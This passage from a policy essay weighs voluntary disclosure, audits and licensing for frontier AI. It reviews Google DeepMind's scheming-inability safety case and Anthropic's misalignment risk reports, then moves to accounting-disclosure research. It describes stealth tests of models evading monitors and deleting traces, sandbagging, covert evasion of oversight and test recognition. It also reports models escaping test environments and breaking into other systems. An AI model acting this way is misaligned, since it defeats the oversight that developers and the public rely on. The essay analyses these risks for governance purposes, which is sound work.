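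Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made a related argument in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). He described how auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to public services such as hospitals and universities. Organisations responded by making themselves easy to audit. They produced records and procedures, which auditors examined more than the work itself. Power does not discuss AI developers either, but the same thing could easily happen at one. The company sets up a risk committee, the committee records its approval of the 10% limit in its minutes, and an auditor confirms that the minutes exist. Everyone could follow this procedure without asking whether 10% was sensible. The "paper safety" that worries Feakins and colleagues is much the same problem.

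Cost is another argument for leaving disclosure voluntary. Leading developers published safety frameworks and system cards before any state required them to. If a mandate mainly adds lawyers, filing deadlines and fear of litigation to work they were already doing, it may produce more guarded language and little new information. Bommasani and colleagues' point that developers already have most of the information supports this argument as much as their own, because it suggests that a company willing to be open does not need a mandate. But under a voluntary system, outsiders learn least about the developers with the most to hide, and any developer can stop publishing when a result is embarrassing.

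Some writers who worry about the downsides of regulation still favour transparency. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues looked for measures that would do little harm even if the feared risks never materialised, and that would not create a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused. The first area on their list is transparency about how far companies have automated AI research.

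In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) tell policymakers to work out which social problems need a meaningful regulatory response, and then what kind of response would help. They do not conclude that governments should leave companies alone. Someone who took catastrophic risk from AI seriously could accept everything they write about disclosure and still favour audits or licences.

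### Trust only after an independent check

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publication alone cannot tell outsiders how far to trust a developer. Some information relevant to a safety claim should stay confidential because it would help attackers or competitors, and the rest often takes an expert to interpret. The company has the information and the expertise, but competition to release models quickly puts pressure on its safety staff to narrow their tests or approve a model early. Brundage and colleagues conclude that independent experts need to see the confidential material and publish findings that others can rely on, as auditors do for company finances.

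A reader of M's transparency report could not tell whether the 200 test runs were the only ones. An auditor with access to the logs might find that the developer had made another 200 runs with better tools, got a worse result and left those runs out.

Brundage and colleagues expect public information to become less adequate over time. Developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use, and they may withhold more details as criminals and foreign governments learn to exploit them. Systems may become too complex for outsiders to understand from their outputs alone, and a model might deliberately perform badly on a test. The audits they propose would therefore cover the whole company, including its internal use of models and the way it makes safety decisions. Each audit would provide one of four levels of assurance.

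They also make an economic argument. A careful developer spends more on safety than a careless one, but both can publish the same reassurances. If customers and insurers cannot tell the two apart, the careful developer gets no commercial benefit from the extra spending. An audit would reveal the difference, but audits also cost money, so companies that volunteer for them could be at a disadvantage to competitors that refuse. This is a reason to make audits compulsory, although Brundage and colleagues put much of their effort into incentives, such as government purchasing rules and insurance.

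The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation applied similar reasoning to California's law in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group called SB 53 a good first step for transparency but opposed using it as a national model. It expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the act includes no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments. It also pointed out that the act sets no minimum standard for those commitments. A developer that finds a catastrophic risk in a model already on sale has no duty under the act to reduce it, unless it has promised to in its own framework.

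Lawmakers have already accepted part of this case. Illinois will require audits from 2028. In California, Newsom signed two bills in September 2026: SB 813, which establishes a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. In November his administration, advised by a panel of four outside experts, went further and recommended that the state set baseline standards and require companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

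Auditors may not be very independent if developers choose and pay them. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who has promoted auditing bills, notes in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

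Bommasani and colleagues might not call such an auditor a third party, because they describe evaluators who work under contract to a developer as "second-party". They value third parties for having no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. They have in mind the thousands of outside researchers who would examine models if they did not risk bans or legal action under developers' terms of service. A hired auditor can see M's logs, which these independent researchers cannot, but it may want the developer's business again next year.

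California's recommendations would have the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and they want a separate body to supervise auditors. Several members of this group work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if auditing spread.

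Better contracts would not answer Power's objection. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing requires meaningful safety standards, and they warn that it could become a "checkbox exercise" if the standards are poor. Without meaningful standards, M's auditor would have no agreed basis for judging the 10% limit.

### A power to refuse

The developer can release M on schedule even if an audit finds serious safety problems. Supporters of licensing would let a regulator block the release, by extending to AI the kind of acceptance regime that already governs nuclear power and petrochemicals.

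The reasoning depends largely on who has the burden of proof. A regulator that can only prosecute must show that the developer broke a rule, perhaps after an accident, while one whose permission the developer needs can wait for a convincing case. If an official does not understand why M's limit is 10%, the developer has to explain it or earn nothing from M, whereas it can ignore a researcher who asks the same question.

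Supporters also assume that some harms are too large to deal with afterwards. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would cover almost none of the damage from a catastrophe, and it may be too small to make a large company delay a profitable model.

A regulator can refuse approval in part. Bommasani and colleagues cite American pesticide regulation as a success. Agencies evaluate toxicity studies and reassess products as the science changes, while conditional registrations and emergency exemptions help farmers avoid losing crops under rules that remain strict. An AI regulator could similarly approve M for a few vetted customers but refuse its sale to the public until the developer justified the 10% limit.

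Support for giving AI regulators this role is cautious or conditional. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues considered licensing as one of several ways to enforce safety standards for frontier models. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before allowing its deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act that would have barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Even that version left the developer to decide whether a risk was unreasonable, subject to a later lawsuit. The rewritten act follows California's template.

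California's November 2026 recommendations would let the state halt AI models in an emergency. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need strong evidence either that a catastrophe was imminent or that people were at serious risk of losing control of the model. Their order would take effect immediately, before court review. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The recommendations would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. None of this has legal force yet. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reported in late November that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation, which Newsom wanted passed before he left office.

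This power to halt M would be weaker than the power to accept or reject an ordinary safety case, because the state would need evidence that M was dangerous, rather than the developer needing evidence that it was safe. An official whose only finding was that the 10% limit was badly justified could refuse to accept a safety case but could not order a shutdown.

Supporters of acceptance have to explain how a regulator would know what to accept. The policy writer Dean Ball concedes in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that the public relies mostly on "faith in the frontier labs" as AI research becomes automated. He still opposed mandatory standards in February 2026, largely because he doubted that policymakers could design them. The evidence dilemma is severe here, since a regulator would have to decide how much safety to demand before there was good evidence about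 the right level. It would hold back useful systems if it demanded too much, or officially endorse weak arguments if it demanded too little. A costly approval process could also favour the largest companies, and Fist and colleagues cite the concentration of power in a few companies as one way a regulatory apparatus might be misused.

Approval at the point of sale would also come too late to prevent incidents during testing. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. A regulator could require approval before a company tests a model or uses it internally, but at that stage even the developer knows less about what the model can do.

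### Questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement turns on five questions that evidence could help to answer.

- Do developers state the judgements on which their conclusions rest? Supporters of disclosure need the answer to be yes, at least for important judgements such as the 10% limit. If developers publish test scores and leave out the choices that give the scores their meaning, outsiders get evidence about the model but little about whether the decision to release it was sound.

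- Does anyone use the judgements that organisations disclose? Sceptics expect almost nobody to. Supporters can accept a very small readership, provided that it includes people who understand the subject and can get the attention of a board, regulator or large customer.

- Does compulsory audit improve the judgements themselves? Brundage and colleagues expect companies to take more care when they know that an outsider will look. On Power's account, one would expect better records and much the same decisions.

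- Does a power of refusal improve them? Supporters of acceptance expect operators to make better arguments, and sometimes safer designs, when they need permission. The number of refusals is a poor measure of this, because a regulator that never refuses may be lax, or operators may be fixing weak cases before they submit them.

- Does a poor disclosure have consequences? These might include a fine, a delayed release, a lost contract or a change to the model. If vague or badly reasoned documents cost developers nothing, a legal duty to publish will do little to improve them, and the case for audits or a power of refusal becomes stronger. If developers do pay for poor disclosures, even occasionally, a fairly light mandate may be worth having.

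## Do developers' documents state the judgements their conclusions rest on?

The longest documents from frontier developers set out an argument and state many doubts about it. They are less clear about the thresholds that decide the outcome, such as how stealthy a model must be to count as dangerous, or how small a risk must be to count as "low". Google DeepMind has published a safety case for one model, Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports, and OpenAI has written a framework to meet its new legal duties.

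### Google DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

A model schemes if it covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. In May 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues went through the argument premise by premise in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), and called it unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying a frontier model.

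The argument rests on two claims. The first is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about language models and their deployment and being able to use those facts. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If both claims hold, the model cannot cause severe harm even if its goals are bad, so Google DeepMind does not have to show that the model's goals are good, which would be much harder.

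Most of the premises are assumptions or judgements.

| Premise | Status | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm | Assumed | A short appeal to history |
| AI agents face oversight at least as close as employees do, and resemble them enough for the comparison to work | Assumed | Analogy |
| Severe harm takes at least basic situational awareness | Assumed | Two cited works, labelled "expert consensus" |
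| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming would need | Judgement | The design of the tests |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Measured | Test results and a few human results |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Judgement | The design of the tests |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the awareness tests | Measured | Test results, against a pass rate that the company chose |

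In one of the five stealth tests, the model had to find an opportunity for subversion, take it, and then alter or delete the traces. In another, it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system would miss it. A third tested whether models could influence people's decisions unnoticed. They succeeded 35% to 56% of the time, although Barrett and colleagues think this measures persuasion more than stealth. In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model had to detect that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file.

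Google DeepMind released the tests, so outsiders can check the measured premises. They have much less information for checking the assumed ones. The company's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a brief assertion in the text.

The choice of "top human-level" stealth as the bar is a key judgement. If Google DeepMind had chosen the stealth of an average employee instead, the same test results might have supported the opposite conclusion. The pass rate set for the awareness tests is another key judgement, and the reviewers suspected that the company had chosen it arbitrarily. It resembles the 10% limit in the safety case for M, the invented model from earlier sections.

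The paper also does not define "severe harm". It gives examples, including persuasion and cyberattacks, but no number of deaths or amount of damage. In a separate paper the company described severe harm as incidents that would "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. Barrett and colleagues had to supply their own definition of roughly $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Without such a figure, two readers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model was safe.

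Google DeepMind was much more open about its doubts. In safety engineering, a "defeater" is a specific doubt that, if true, would break a step in a safety case. The reviewers list 20 defeaters and credit half of them to the company. For example, a model might act too quickly for its overseers, or the company might supervise AI less closely than people to save money. The model might also have done badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The company expected its case to hold for the near future, but it didn't estimate how large these risks were or explain why it found them acceptable.

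Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether the safety case had informed the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or was a piece of research. The model card, a short document that accompanies a release, cites the case and reports that the model had not reached the company's alert threshold, but Google DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers were also unsure whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

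### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic published its first risk report in October 2025, as practice for duties it might later take on under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe.

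The pilot considered nine pathways to catastrophe, such as a model planting hidden weaknesses in code, copying itself to outside computers or manipulating decisions in a major government. For each pathway, Anthropic listed the factors that reduced the risk and estimated how strong each one was. Three general claims about its Claude Opus 4 model supported the whole argument, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out:

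- Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

The argument was thus largely about inability, and it weakened over time, as Buhl and colleagues had predicted such arguments would. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 no longer made a separate claim about unreliability, but gave it as one reason to think that the model could not undermine the tests of its own behaviour. None of the eight main claims in the August 2026 report is about general unreliability.

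Anthropic's overall risk rating changed more slowly. The rating for Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", according to NDTV. In April 2026, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. In August the rating rose to "low".

### The argument behind "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through the part on misalignment, which the report defines as reasoning inside a model that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or otherwise clearly objectionable.

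Anthropic divides the main risk into three kinds. It already knows about some misalignment. Other misalignment might be unknown but pervasive, showing up across many situations, or unknown and confined to particular contexts. For each kind, the company breaks the risk down in the same way:

risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

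The eight claims mostly supply values for these terms, in words:

1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight without leaving evidence.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment in particular contexts is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
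6. They are somewhat likely to prevent it if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive.
7. The list of pathways is sufficient.
8. The risk from misalignment that somebody deliberately engineered is low.

This is an improvement on a single verdict because a critic can say which claim is wrong. But readers may attach different numbers to the words. "Somewhat likely" could mean 55% to one reader and 80% to another. The first would then expect the safeguards to fail to prevent 45% of the harm and the second 20%, so their risk estimates would differ by a factor of more than two even if they agreed about the evidence.

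Claim 3 depends on a less obvious judgement about how far its evidence overlaps. Anthropic offers four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers tried to train misaligned models, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. In its headings, Anthropic calls hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each line alone, but "very unlikely" on all four together. If each line alone would cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third, four independent lines would cut them by a factor of 81, but four lines that all reflected the same underlying fact would cut them by a factor closer to 3. The degree of overlap therefore matters more than the exact strength of any one line.

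Several of Anthropic's claims overlap because they depend on Claim 1. A lack of suspicious behaviour is reassuring only if a misaligned model would have shown some. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if models did have strong covert capabilities. This acknowledgement partly answers METR's request about the pilot, in which it was hard to tell which pieces of evidence would change the conclusion if they were wrong.

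The August rating is the clearest example of a disclosed judgement in any of these documents. Anthropic reasoned that the eight claims implied a "very low" risk, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers can see what the argument implied, what the company decided instead, and why, which is much the same as what the accounting rule on judgements requires managers to disclose. However, the choice may have made no practical difference. thezvi points out that Claim 8 puts one part of the risk at "low", so the total could hardly be "very low".

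### Uncertainties, thresholds and errors

The August report describes how the misalignment argument could fail. Models might be better at hiding than Anthropic believes, their abilities might change suddenly as they grow, and some forms of context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Models might also recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers its methods for measuring this awareness imperfect. An accountant would also want a sensitivity analysis showing, for example, whether the rating would change if models recognised twice as many tests as Anthropic thinks.

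A developer can become less confident in a risk rating without changing it, and a reader who sees only the rating would miss this. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as "low" in August, but with noticeably less confidence than before, because its models now score close to the maximum on its best tests. Those tests can no longer distinguish a model just above a dangerous level from one far above it.

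The choice of pathways is also a judgement. The pilot listed nine, and the August report lists eight, omitting leaks that would sabotage the developer. thezvi doubts Claim 7, that the list is sufficient, because ruling out eight imagined disasters does little to rule out one that nobody imagined. He also notes that the threat model sets aside sloppy work and honest mistakes by a model, although these could do comparable damage.

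Between February and August, Anthropic also rewrote two thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The report lists both changes near the beginning, so readers don't have to compare editions to find them. According to thezvi, the weapons threshold now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, which would exclude other ways a model might help. He expects developers to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Disclosing such changes lets readers judge whether that has happened, but it doesn't stop a company from making them.

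Some factual errors would stay hidden even if a company stated all its judgements. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it wrote its February report, and in August it revised that report's conclusion on chemical and biological risk for the worse.

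Anthropic made a smaller correction three days after publishing its April update, clarifying that its testers had tried to defeat one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. The original wording would have led readers to trust the monitoring more than the evidence justified.

### What Anthropic redacts

Anthropic (2025) said it removed text from the pilot that could have helped people misuse its models, as well as commercially sensitive information that would not have benefited the public enough to justify publishing it. METR, which saw both versions, describes the redactions as relatively small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data, trains its models and changes them between generations, as well as the status of its internal research. The public version marks each redaction where it occurs.

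METR considered only one group of redactions material to its assessment. These concerned how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and how Opus 4 differed from its successor, Opus 4.1. The details mattered because part of the argument relied on the new models being similar to old ones. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a sentence to the public version saying it had shared an estimate of the increase in computing power with the reviewers. A public reader therefore knows that the evidence exists and which claim it supports, but has to trust METR about what it shows.

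Such redactions hide evidence but leave the reasoning visible. That seems a reasonable compromise. It would be worse for a company to publish its test scores but remove its explanation of why it accepted the risk.

### OpenAI's framework for legal disclosure

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's safety practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026). It covers models that the company has released and, in some cases, models that it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. The framework consists of standing rules, so it does not give the company's reasons for accepting the risk of any particular model. A reader would have to look for those in that model's system card, where SB 53 requires only a summary.

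OpenAI still bases its decisions on an older and broader set of rules, the Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices that go beyond the law. The newer legal document applies the relevant parts of that framework. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may be harder to enforce under SB 53. A company that wanted to limit its legal exposure would therefore have reason to keep its most demanding commitments out of the legal document, though there is no evidence that OpenAI did so.

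### Comparing the arguments

The table compares Google DeepMind's case with Anthropic's first and latest reports. It leaves out OpenAI's framework, which contains no argument about a particular model.

| | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Anthropic, 2025 pilot | Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and decision | Concerns internal use; link to the release decision unclear | Practice for later duties; models already deployed | Periodic report, including two models that Anthropic has no plans to release widely |
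| Threshold | No definition of "severe harm" or "basic" awareness | Actions that contribute "significantly" to later catastrophe | A section of definitions; ratings in words |
| Uncertainty | Long list of doubts, with no estimate of their size | One overall rating, plus the strength of each mitigating factor | Separate wording for each claim and a section on limitations |
| What would void the argument | Covers immediate successors for four months; no measurable trigger | Covers some later models; critical evidence unclear | Many claims fail if Claim 1 does |
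| Dissent | The company's own doubts | Internal and outside reviews published with it | A review by Claude inside the report |

The conditions that would invalidate a safety case deserve more attention than they get. Google DeepMind's four-month limit is easy to apply, but a specified trigger would be better than a date, because developers are working to improve some of the abilities that the case says are missing. One is a model's understanding of its situation, which also makes it a more useful assistant. Barrett and colleagues wanted Google DeepMind to state what behaviour would show that the case no longer held. Anthropic's Claim 1 comes closer to this. An outside tester who found a model that could reliably hide its reasoning from its overseers would know which conclusions to discard.

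Anthropic has done more than Google DeepMind to publish criticism of its own arguments. It released the pilot together with METR's review and one by its own employees, so readers could see the disagreements as well as the argument. The August report includes an assessment of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which raises the concern that the company might train its models, even unintentionally, to do well on the tests it uses to check them. Claude is an unusual critic, because it is the subject of the report and Anthropic decides how to train it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the authority to request an outside review of the report but had not done so, according to thezvi.

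METR's review of the misalignment section came two months later. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and say that Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, although the company made no redactions. Anthropic could have used that right to block an unfavourable review, but METR has published criticism of the company's reports. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that this section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

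How complete a document looks depends heavily on the standard used to judge it. METR scored the pilot's claims for adequacy of information, meaning whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly or left ambiguities that a little more information would resolve. Of the 15 claims it scored, 12 had sufficient information and three had significant but non-critical gaps: the overall conclusion and the claims about two pathways, targeted sabotage of safety research and poisoning of future models' training data. METR had also seen the unredacted report and interviewed employees, so someone with only the public version might have given lower marks.

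Barrett and colleagues applied a checklist from older safety-critical industries to Google DeepMind's case. They looked for its purpose, the exact safety property it claimed, descriptions of the system and its setting, and a justified period of validity, and found something missing from each. METR did not use the same checklist for Anthropic's pilot, so this does not prove that the pilot was the better document. A developer could explain all its evidence clearly and still not say why it set its threshold where it did.

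## Who reads and uses disclosed judgements in company accounts

Financial reporting has the longest record of requiring disclosure of judgements, and it covers thousands of companies, so researchers can measure effects that nobody could yet measure among a handful of AI developers. Few people open a company's annual report when it comes out, although investors who compared it with the previous year's could have learned something useful. When auditors began to name the hardest judgements in company accounts, share prices hardly reacted, but American managers rewrote the notes that the auditors had highlighted.

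### How many people open an annual report

Listed American companies file their annual report, the 10-K, on EDGAR, the public website of the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) analysed EDGAR's logs of document requests from 2003 to 2012 and found that investors requested the average listed company's 10-K only 28.4 times in total immediately after it was filed.

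Some companies must file a 10-K even though their shares do not trade publicly, for example because they have sold bonds. The reports of companies with traded shares were requested more often, but the difference was surprisingly small, given that the other reports are of little use for valuing shares. Loughran and McDonald conclude that investors generally do not research the businesses whose shares they buy.

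The logs miss some readers. Li and Sun note in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns* that investors also get company information from companies' own websites, Yahoo Finance and Bloomberg. An analyst might download a 10-K once and then write about it for hundreds of clients. But the logs can overstate reading, since a person who opens a 10-K may never reach the note about a doubtful estimate a hundred pages in. The data are also old, and software can now compare thousands of filings cheaply.

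A small readership can still affect prices. Researchers studied nearly all the annual and quarterly reports filed on EDGAR between 1996 and 2001 and found that share prices moved more than usual on the filing date and for a day or two afterwards, especially for annual reports. Investors also go back to old reports. When requests for filings that are months or years old increase, trading volume and price movements tend to be higher over the next two hours. The reading may not cause the trading, because news could prompt both.

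### Changed wording and later returns

*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) examined changes in the language and structure of American companies' regular reports. It tested a hypothetical portfolio that bought shares in companies whose reports had stayed much the same and bet against companies whose reports had changed. The portfolio earned up to 1.88% a month, or more than 22% a year, beyond the return that standard models predict for its risk. Changes to annual reports also predicted companies' later earnings, profitability, news and bankruptcies.

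The share prices did not react when the changed reports came out. Cohen and colleagues think investors were not paying attention, which fits Loughran and McDonald's count of requests.

Suppose a manufacturer says in its accounts for three years that it does not expect to lose much from a lawsuit. In the fourth year it says it cannot reliably estimate the loss. Almost nobody compares the two reports, so the share price does not change. Eight months later the court orders the manufacturer to pay £60 million and the price drops. An investor who had noticed the new sentence could have sold before the drop. If hundreds of investors had noticed it, their selling would have pushed the price down at once, and researchers would have found no delayed return. The small readership therefore helps to explain why the later returns were so large.

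Changes in wording are probably informative because companies reuse most of their text. A manager or lawyer who edits a paragraph that has been unchanged for years usually has a reason, and it is more often bad news than good. Readers can learn from a change even when both the old and new wording are vague.

This is limited evidence about judgements, because Cohen and colleagues measured changes to whole reports, which include lists of risks and descriptions of the business as well as the notes on judgements. The 1.88% is also the top of a range, before the costs of trading and of borrowing shares to bet against. And the disclosures did not help investors who held the shares until the price fell. Ben-Shahar and Schneider, the law professors who think mandated disclosure fails, could cite those investors, while supporters of disclosure could answer that the reports contained a real warning,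 available to anyone who looked.

### What companies write about their estimates

In the US, the SEC's Regulation S-K requires listed companies to discuss their critical accounting estimates, those that are highly uncertain and could materially affect the company's results or financial condition. A company must explain why each estimate is uncertain. If the information is material and reasonably available, it must also report how much the estimate has changed and how sensitive the reported figure is to the assumptions behind it. The international accounting standard IAS 1 suggests similar disclosures.

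A company can largely meet such a rule with boilerplate, standard wording that would suit almost any company. An example is "Our provision for legal claims involves significant judgement, and actual results may differ." A more useful note would read: "We set aside £20 million. Our lawyers consider anything from £5 million to £45 million possible, and we chose a figure in the lower half because two similar claims against us failed." Readers could then ask whether the earlier claims were similar.

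The people suing the company would also read that note and learn that its own lawyers think £45 million is possible. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to be vague as well as a self-serving one, and an outsider can't easily tell which applies. AI developers have a comparable excuse when the details of a safety test might help an attacker.

The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regularly reviews these notes. ICAEW found that they repeatedly topped the FRC's list of concerns, which suggests that FRC staff read them but that years of official criticism have not made them reliably good. A company that knows what the FRC wants can still copy last year's note, since the FRC may not select its accounts for review this year.

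### Investors' reactions when auditors name the hard judgements

Managers write the notes, so regulators have also tried to get auditors to say which parts of the accounts were hardest to judge. Traditional audit reports gave little more than a pass or fail. Miguel Minutti-Meza's *The art of conversation* compares them to an emissions test that shows owners their car has passed but not how it did against other cars.

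The FRC was one of the first regulators to require a longer, "expanded" audit report. From 2013, auditors of companies with a premium listing in London had to describe the risks of misstatement that had most affected their audit, state how large an error they would treat as material and explain what the audit had covered. Nearly 70 other jurisdictions adopted similar rules. The United States followed in 2019 for the largest listed companies and at the end of 2020 for others. American auditors must describe each critical audit matter, an issue that concerns a material part of the accounts and "involved especially challenging, subjective, or complex auditor judgment". Unlike British auditors, they do not have to disclose how large an error they would treat as material.

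*Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2018) studied four years around the British change. It compared companies that had to switch to the new report with companies that kept the old one, to separate the rule's effect from general market movements. It found no significant effect on investors' reactions, audit fees or audit quality.

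Other accounting researchers then tested three explanations for the missing reaction and found support for one, that investors already knew about the risks. Companies had often disclosed the same risks before the auditors did, in previous annual reports, earnings announcements and conference calls. The evidence did not support the other two explanations, that investors needed more time or that auditors were naming irrelevant risks. Returns over periods of up to a year showed no delayed effect, and the risks auditors named did bear on how the market valued companies. The sample was large enough to detect a price movement of about 0.19% for each additional risk, so the researchers are unlikely to have missed an effect large enough to matter in practice.

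Investors in small companies have fewer other sources of information, so they might be expected to benefit more from expanded audit reports. *The consequences of expanded audit reports for small and risky companies* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2025) studied London's Alternative Investment Market, where the reports were required from 2017. An earlier version, *Consequences of the expanded audit report for small and high-risk companies*, found only a marginal increase in trading when the annual reports came out, and the result was fragile. *Consequences of the Adoption of the Expanded Auditor's Report* (Liao, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2022) studied Hong Kong and found support for the complaint that expanded reports contain little that is specific to the company or relevant to its value.

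Minutti-Meza took part in the London and Hong Kong research, so these results are not entirely independent. But Burke, Hoitash and colleagues (2023) reached much the same conclusion with American data in *The Disclosure and Consequences of US Critical Audit Matters*. On average, critical audit matters gave the market no additional information. The researchers also built a model to predict the number and subjects of the matters an auditor would report for each company. They found limited early evidence that share prices fell when an auditor reported something the model had not predicted. This fits the British explanation, because investors can only react to a warning if they did not already know about the problem.

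Some evidence points the other way. *Are Auditor and Audit Committee Report Changes Useful to Investors?* covers the same British reforms and reports that information asymmetry, the gap between what better-informed and worse-informed investors know, fell significantly afterwards, especially at companies about which little information had been available. In the United States, *Critical Audit Matters* (2022) examines the first large companies to receive the new reports, between July 2019 and May 2020, and links longer descriptions of critical audit matters to more volatile share prices. It explores the explanation that investors wrongly treat a longer description as a sign of a riskier company. However, complicated companies may have both longer descriptions and more volatile shares, and the period includes the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when almost every share price was volatile.

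The first review by the American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), found in 2020 that some investors were reading about critical audit matters and considered them useful, but that awareness was still developing. Its second, the *Interim Analysis Report* (2022), drew on surveys of investors and auditors, interviews with managers and audit committee chairs, and a statistical analysis. According to Deloitte's *PCAOB Issues Interim Analysis Report on Critical Audit Matters* (2022), the regulator again concluded that investors' awareness and use of these disclosures "continues to develop".

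Auditors reported fewer critical audit matters over time. Wiseman, writing for the accounting firm SingerLewak, gives an average of 1.7 per report in the first review, most often about revenue, goodwill, other intangible assets and the purchase of other businesses. The average in the second was 1.42, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB report analyzes reporting critical audit matters*. The second figure includes smaller companies, so the two are not directly comparable, but the PCAOB also reported that the average had declined and that more reports contained just one matter. The regulator had said it expected at least one in most audits, and some auditors may have concluded that one was enough.

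### Why an auditor's warning can be accurate and useless

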